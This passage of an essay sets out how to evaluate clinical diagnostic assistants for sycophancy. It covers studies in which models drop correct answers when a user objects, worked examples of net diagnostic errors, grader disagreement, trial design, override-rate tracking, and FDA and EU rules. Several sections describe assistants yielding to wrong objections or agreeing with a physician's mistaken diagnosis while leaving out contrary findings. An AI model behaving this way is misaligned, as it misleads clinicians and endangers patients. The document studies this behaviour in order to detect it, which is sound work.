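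Lee's simulated user objected to every answer, but a real physician will presumably object more often when the assistant is wrong. The relevant *a* is therefore the assistant's accuracy in the cases she disputes, which should be lower than its accuracy overall, so her objections should help more than the scripted ones did. Lee tested only four small open models, with multiple-choice questions and a single uninformative challenge, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a current clinical assistant. But testing an assistant with the reply limit that physicians will use takes little effort.

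### Wording

Small differences in wording can also distort a comparison. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed to a right answer in 43.5% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. The models also seemed to yield more when the objection came before their answer than after.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones said only that the model was wrong. They added a late objection that also named one. In tests on small open models, naming an answer made the models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both objections named an answer, the timing result reversed in three of five comparisons, and a model that had already answered was more likely to give in. Getting an assistant's answer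 first therefore doesn't necessarily protect that answer from a later objection.

"Are you sure?" and "I think it's heart failure" are different tests, so an evaluator comparing senior and junior physicians should use the same wording for both. Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction to answer concisely from the objection to the original question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 54.7% to 42.8% but barely changed how often it corrected wrong ones. A single rate combining the two would have dropped only about 5 points, without showing that the drop came mostly from fewer abandoned right answers.

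### The same assistant in two populations

Suppose an assistant challenges 60% of wrong first diagnoses and 10% of right ones. Physicians accept half of the challenges to wrong diagnoses and a fifth of the challenges to right ones. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that accepting a challenge always corrects a wrong diagnosis and always makes a right one wrong. The table applies them to two groups of 1,000 patients.

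| | 200 first diagnoses wrong | 50 first diagnoses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right challenges | 120 | 30 |
| Wrong challenges | 80 | 95 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 15 |
| New errors | 16 | 19 |
| Share of challenges that are right | 60% | 24% |
| Wrong diagnoses afterwards | 156 | 54 |

The assistant and the physicians behave identically in both groups, but the assistant removes a net 44 errors in the first group and adds a net 4 in the second. The assistant breaks even when 6.25% of first diagnoses are wrong.

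Test designers often make half of the physicians' hypotheses wrong so that they have plenty of both right and wrong ones. In such a test, 86% of this assistant's challenges would be right, and it would look excellent. Studies of hospital admissions found that only about one in ten hypotheses was wrong, and at that rate only 40% of its challenges would be right. It would correct 30 errors and introduce 18 if physicians accepted a fifth of its wrong challenges. If they accepted a third, it would introduce as many errors as it corrected.

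Evaluators should therefore report how often the assistant challenges wrong hypotheses, how often it challenges right ones, and how often physicians accept each kind of challenge. A hospital can then combine these four rates with its own error rate to estimate the effect on its diagnoses. The estimate will be approximate because alert fatigue can change how often physicians accept challenges. It also won't measure harm, since it only counts diagnoses. Catching 15 missed blood clots would easily justify 19 unnecessary blood tests, and the rule for deciding whether to raise a single challenge allows this kind of trade-off.

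### When the right answer is uncertain

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the right diagnosis. Evaluators usually rely on physicians' judgements or on the final diagnosis in the record, and either can be wrong.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' replies to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only about two graders. They tended to agree about clearly good or bad replies and split over borderline ones. The paper also cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. Disagreement over borderline cases is a particular problem for testing pushback, because a well-judged challenge will often concern such a case.

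Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, although this explained only around 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. It is therefore worth stating in a test case whether the physician has examined the man's calf, but graders will still disagree about many clear cases.

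Errors in the final diagnosis cause a different problem, because they make a physician's wrong first diagnosis look right. Suppose the assistant runs on the group with 200 wrong first diagnoses, nobody sees its output, and the hospital never notices 40 of the errors. The final diagnosis will repeat those 40 errors. The assistant challenged 24 of them, and the evaluators will count all 24 challenges as wrong, so its share of right challenges will appear to be 48% instead of 60%. A sycophantic assistant that had agreed with the physicians would get credit for the same 24 patients.

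Once physicians can see the assistant's challenges, the reference standard changes again, because the challenges affect which patients are tested. A patient whose diagnosis the assistant questions is more likely to have a scan, which may reveal a small clot that nobody would otherwise have found. Patients whose diagnoses it doesn't question have fewer scans, so the errors it misses are more likely to go undetected. Following all patients in the same way for 30 days reduces this bias, as does giving further tests, where safe, to a random sample of patients whose diagnoses weren't questioned.

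For cases without a definitive test, several physicians could review the whole record, including what happened later, without knowing which diagnosis came from the assistant. If they can't agree, evaluators should report the case as unresolved. Choosing the majority view would hide the uncertainty, and counting the case against the assistant would penalise it for disagreeing with the physician on a case where experts also disagree.

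### From simulation to a live trial

An assistant should pass through several kinds of test before physicians rely on it, because each one can answer questions that the others can't.

| Stage | Who sees the challenges | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody, then physicians working on practice cases | Answers kept and corrected; challenges to right and wrong hypotheses; how often physicians accept each kind |
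| Silent running | Researchers only | Share of challenges that are right; accuracy of probabilities; challenges per shift; hours gained |
| Randomised trial | Physicians in one group | Missed diagnoses, deaths and complications; unnecessary tests; delays; right diagnoses abandoned |
| Routine use | All physicians | Acceptance of right and wrong challenges each month; trust; effects of software updates |

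Researchers can safely give physicians wrong challenges on purpose only at the simulation stage. Simulations need a comparison group, as the ALLIANCE trial shows. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Kremer and colleagues gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals. Physicians who used Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic assistant, raised the accuracy of their leading diagnosis from 22.2% to 33.3%. Those who used conventional search tools went from 23.3% to 35.0%. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the assistant with an 11-point gain. Physicians who used the assistant were faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for those who used conventional search.

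Running the assistant silently, with its output hidden from physicians, shows how well it handles real records. A simulated case may include the finding that the left calf is swollen, but on the ward the measurement may be missing, or a nurse may enter it two hours later. Researchers can also see how long the physician took to notice each error without help, and therefore how much time a challenge would have saved.

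This stage creates an ethical problem, because the software may detect a dangerous error that nobody on the ward has noticed, as with the young adult in Kenya whose clinician couldn't see AI Consult's red alerts. A hospital should decide beforehand whether anyone will watch the silent output and when that person must step in. Stepping in will spoil some of the data, but that seems acceptable.

The randomised trial then shows whether patients benefit. Randomising physicians or whole wards is usually better than randomising patients, because a physician who learns from a challenge about one patient will treat the next patient differently. The comparison group could receive a simple request to reconsider the diagnosis, so that researchers don't credit the assistant with the benefit of a second look.

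### Trust and overrides over months

A trial lasting a few weeks can't show how physicians will treat the assistant once they are used to it. Most hospitals could easily track the override rate, the share of the assistant's challenges that physicians reject, but it can stay constant while physicians' judgement gets worse. Suppose the assistant raises 100 challenges a month, of which 60 are right. If physicians reject the 40 wrong challenges one month and 40 of the right ones a year later, the override rate is 40% both times.

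| Invented figures | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Right challenges accepted, of 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong challenges accepted, of 40 | 8 | 18 |
| Override rate | 62% | 62% |

By the sixth month, physicians are rejecting more of the assistant's correct challenges and accepting more of its incorrect ones, but the override rate hasn't changed. To detect this, a hospital would have to review a random sample of accepted and rejected challenges every month and decide which were right.

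Surveys of trust have a similar weakness, since more trust is an improvement only if the assistant's accuracy justifies it. Researchers could ask physicians what share of the assistant's challenges they think are right, then compare their guesses with the share found to be right in the reviewed sample. A physician who guesses 90% when the true figure is 60% trusts the assistant too much.

Developers also replace the underlying model from time to time. A new version may be more accurate but challenge physicians less often, or drop its objections more readily, so a hospital should rerun the simulation and a short silent test before switching. Otherwise, a change in the override rate could come from the physicians, the software or both.

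### Why rare harms need large trials

A trial needs far more patients when the outcome it measures is rare. Suppose an assistant prevents a fifth of serious harms, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of patients would otherwise suffer harm, they need about 3,200 patients in each group. At 2%, they need about 17,000, and at 0.1%, about 350,000.

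These numbers are right only if each patient's outcome is independent of the others'. In a trial that randomises physicians, patients of the same physician tend to have somewhat similar outcomes. If each physician treats 100 patients and the correlation between those patients' outcomes is 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients. This is why even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, couldn't distinguish a large benefit from none.

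Rare harms from wrong challenges are just as hard to rule out. If a trial uses the assistant's advice for 1,000 patients and none of them has a fatal bleed from an unnecessary blood thinner, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, because with no events among *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*. A hospital with 100,000 such patients a year could then have up to about 300 of these deaths annually, even though the trial had none.

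Researchers can run a smaller trial by enrolling patients at higher risk, such as breathless people who have recently had surgery. They could also measure an earlier step, such as the time to a D-dimer test in patients who turn out to have a clot. Both are sensible, but an assistant that helps high-risk patients may be a nuisance when used for other patients, and a faster test doesn't always lead to a better outcome. A large hospital group could keep collecting evidence after the first trial by introducing the assistant ward by ward in random order and comparing wards that have it with those still waiting.

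### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some diagnostic software from medical device rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which programs are exempt in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The 6 January version didn't specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

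Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the most relevant of the law's four criteria, which requires the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA will also ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Another National Law Review article lists what the software should explain in plain language, including its data sources, methods, validation and limitations.

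A sycophantic assistant could satisfy the requirement for independent review, which protects physicians from bad reasons much better than from missing ones. It might tell the breathless man's physician that his crackles, swollen ankles and high BNP support heart failure. She could check all three and find them correct without realizing that the assistant had not mentioned his calf.

The FDA may ask for more from devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking comments on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether some of these devices must demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of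 regulatory professionals, reports that the discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments.

A competence test could be a good place to examine disagreement, but only if it includes physicians' opinions. GPT-4o answered nearly all of the MED-STRESS questions correctly when it worked alone, so it would have passed an ordinary exam on them. The discussion paper also proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports. An assistant that only comments on a physician's diagnosis appears to act with little independence, but if it repeats her mistake, she may be less likely to find it than if she had no assistant.

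The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, and disregard or override that output. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that requires third-party assessment, but these obligations don't yet apply to medical devices.

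Article 14 protects a physician's ability to disagree with the software. Neither it nor the four US criteria require a developer to show that the software can object to a wrong diagnosis, or that it drops an objection when the physician supplies good evidence. A hospital that wants evidence of either must ask the developer for test results or run the tests itself.
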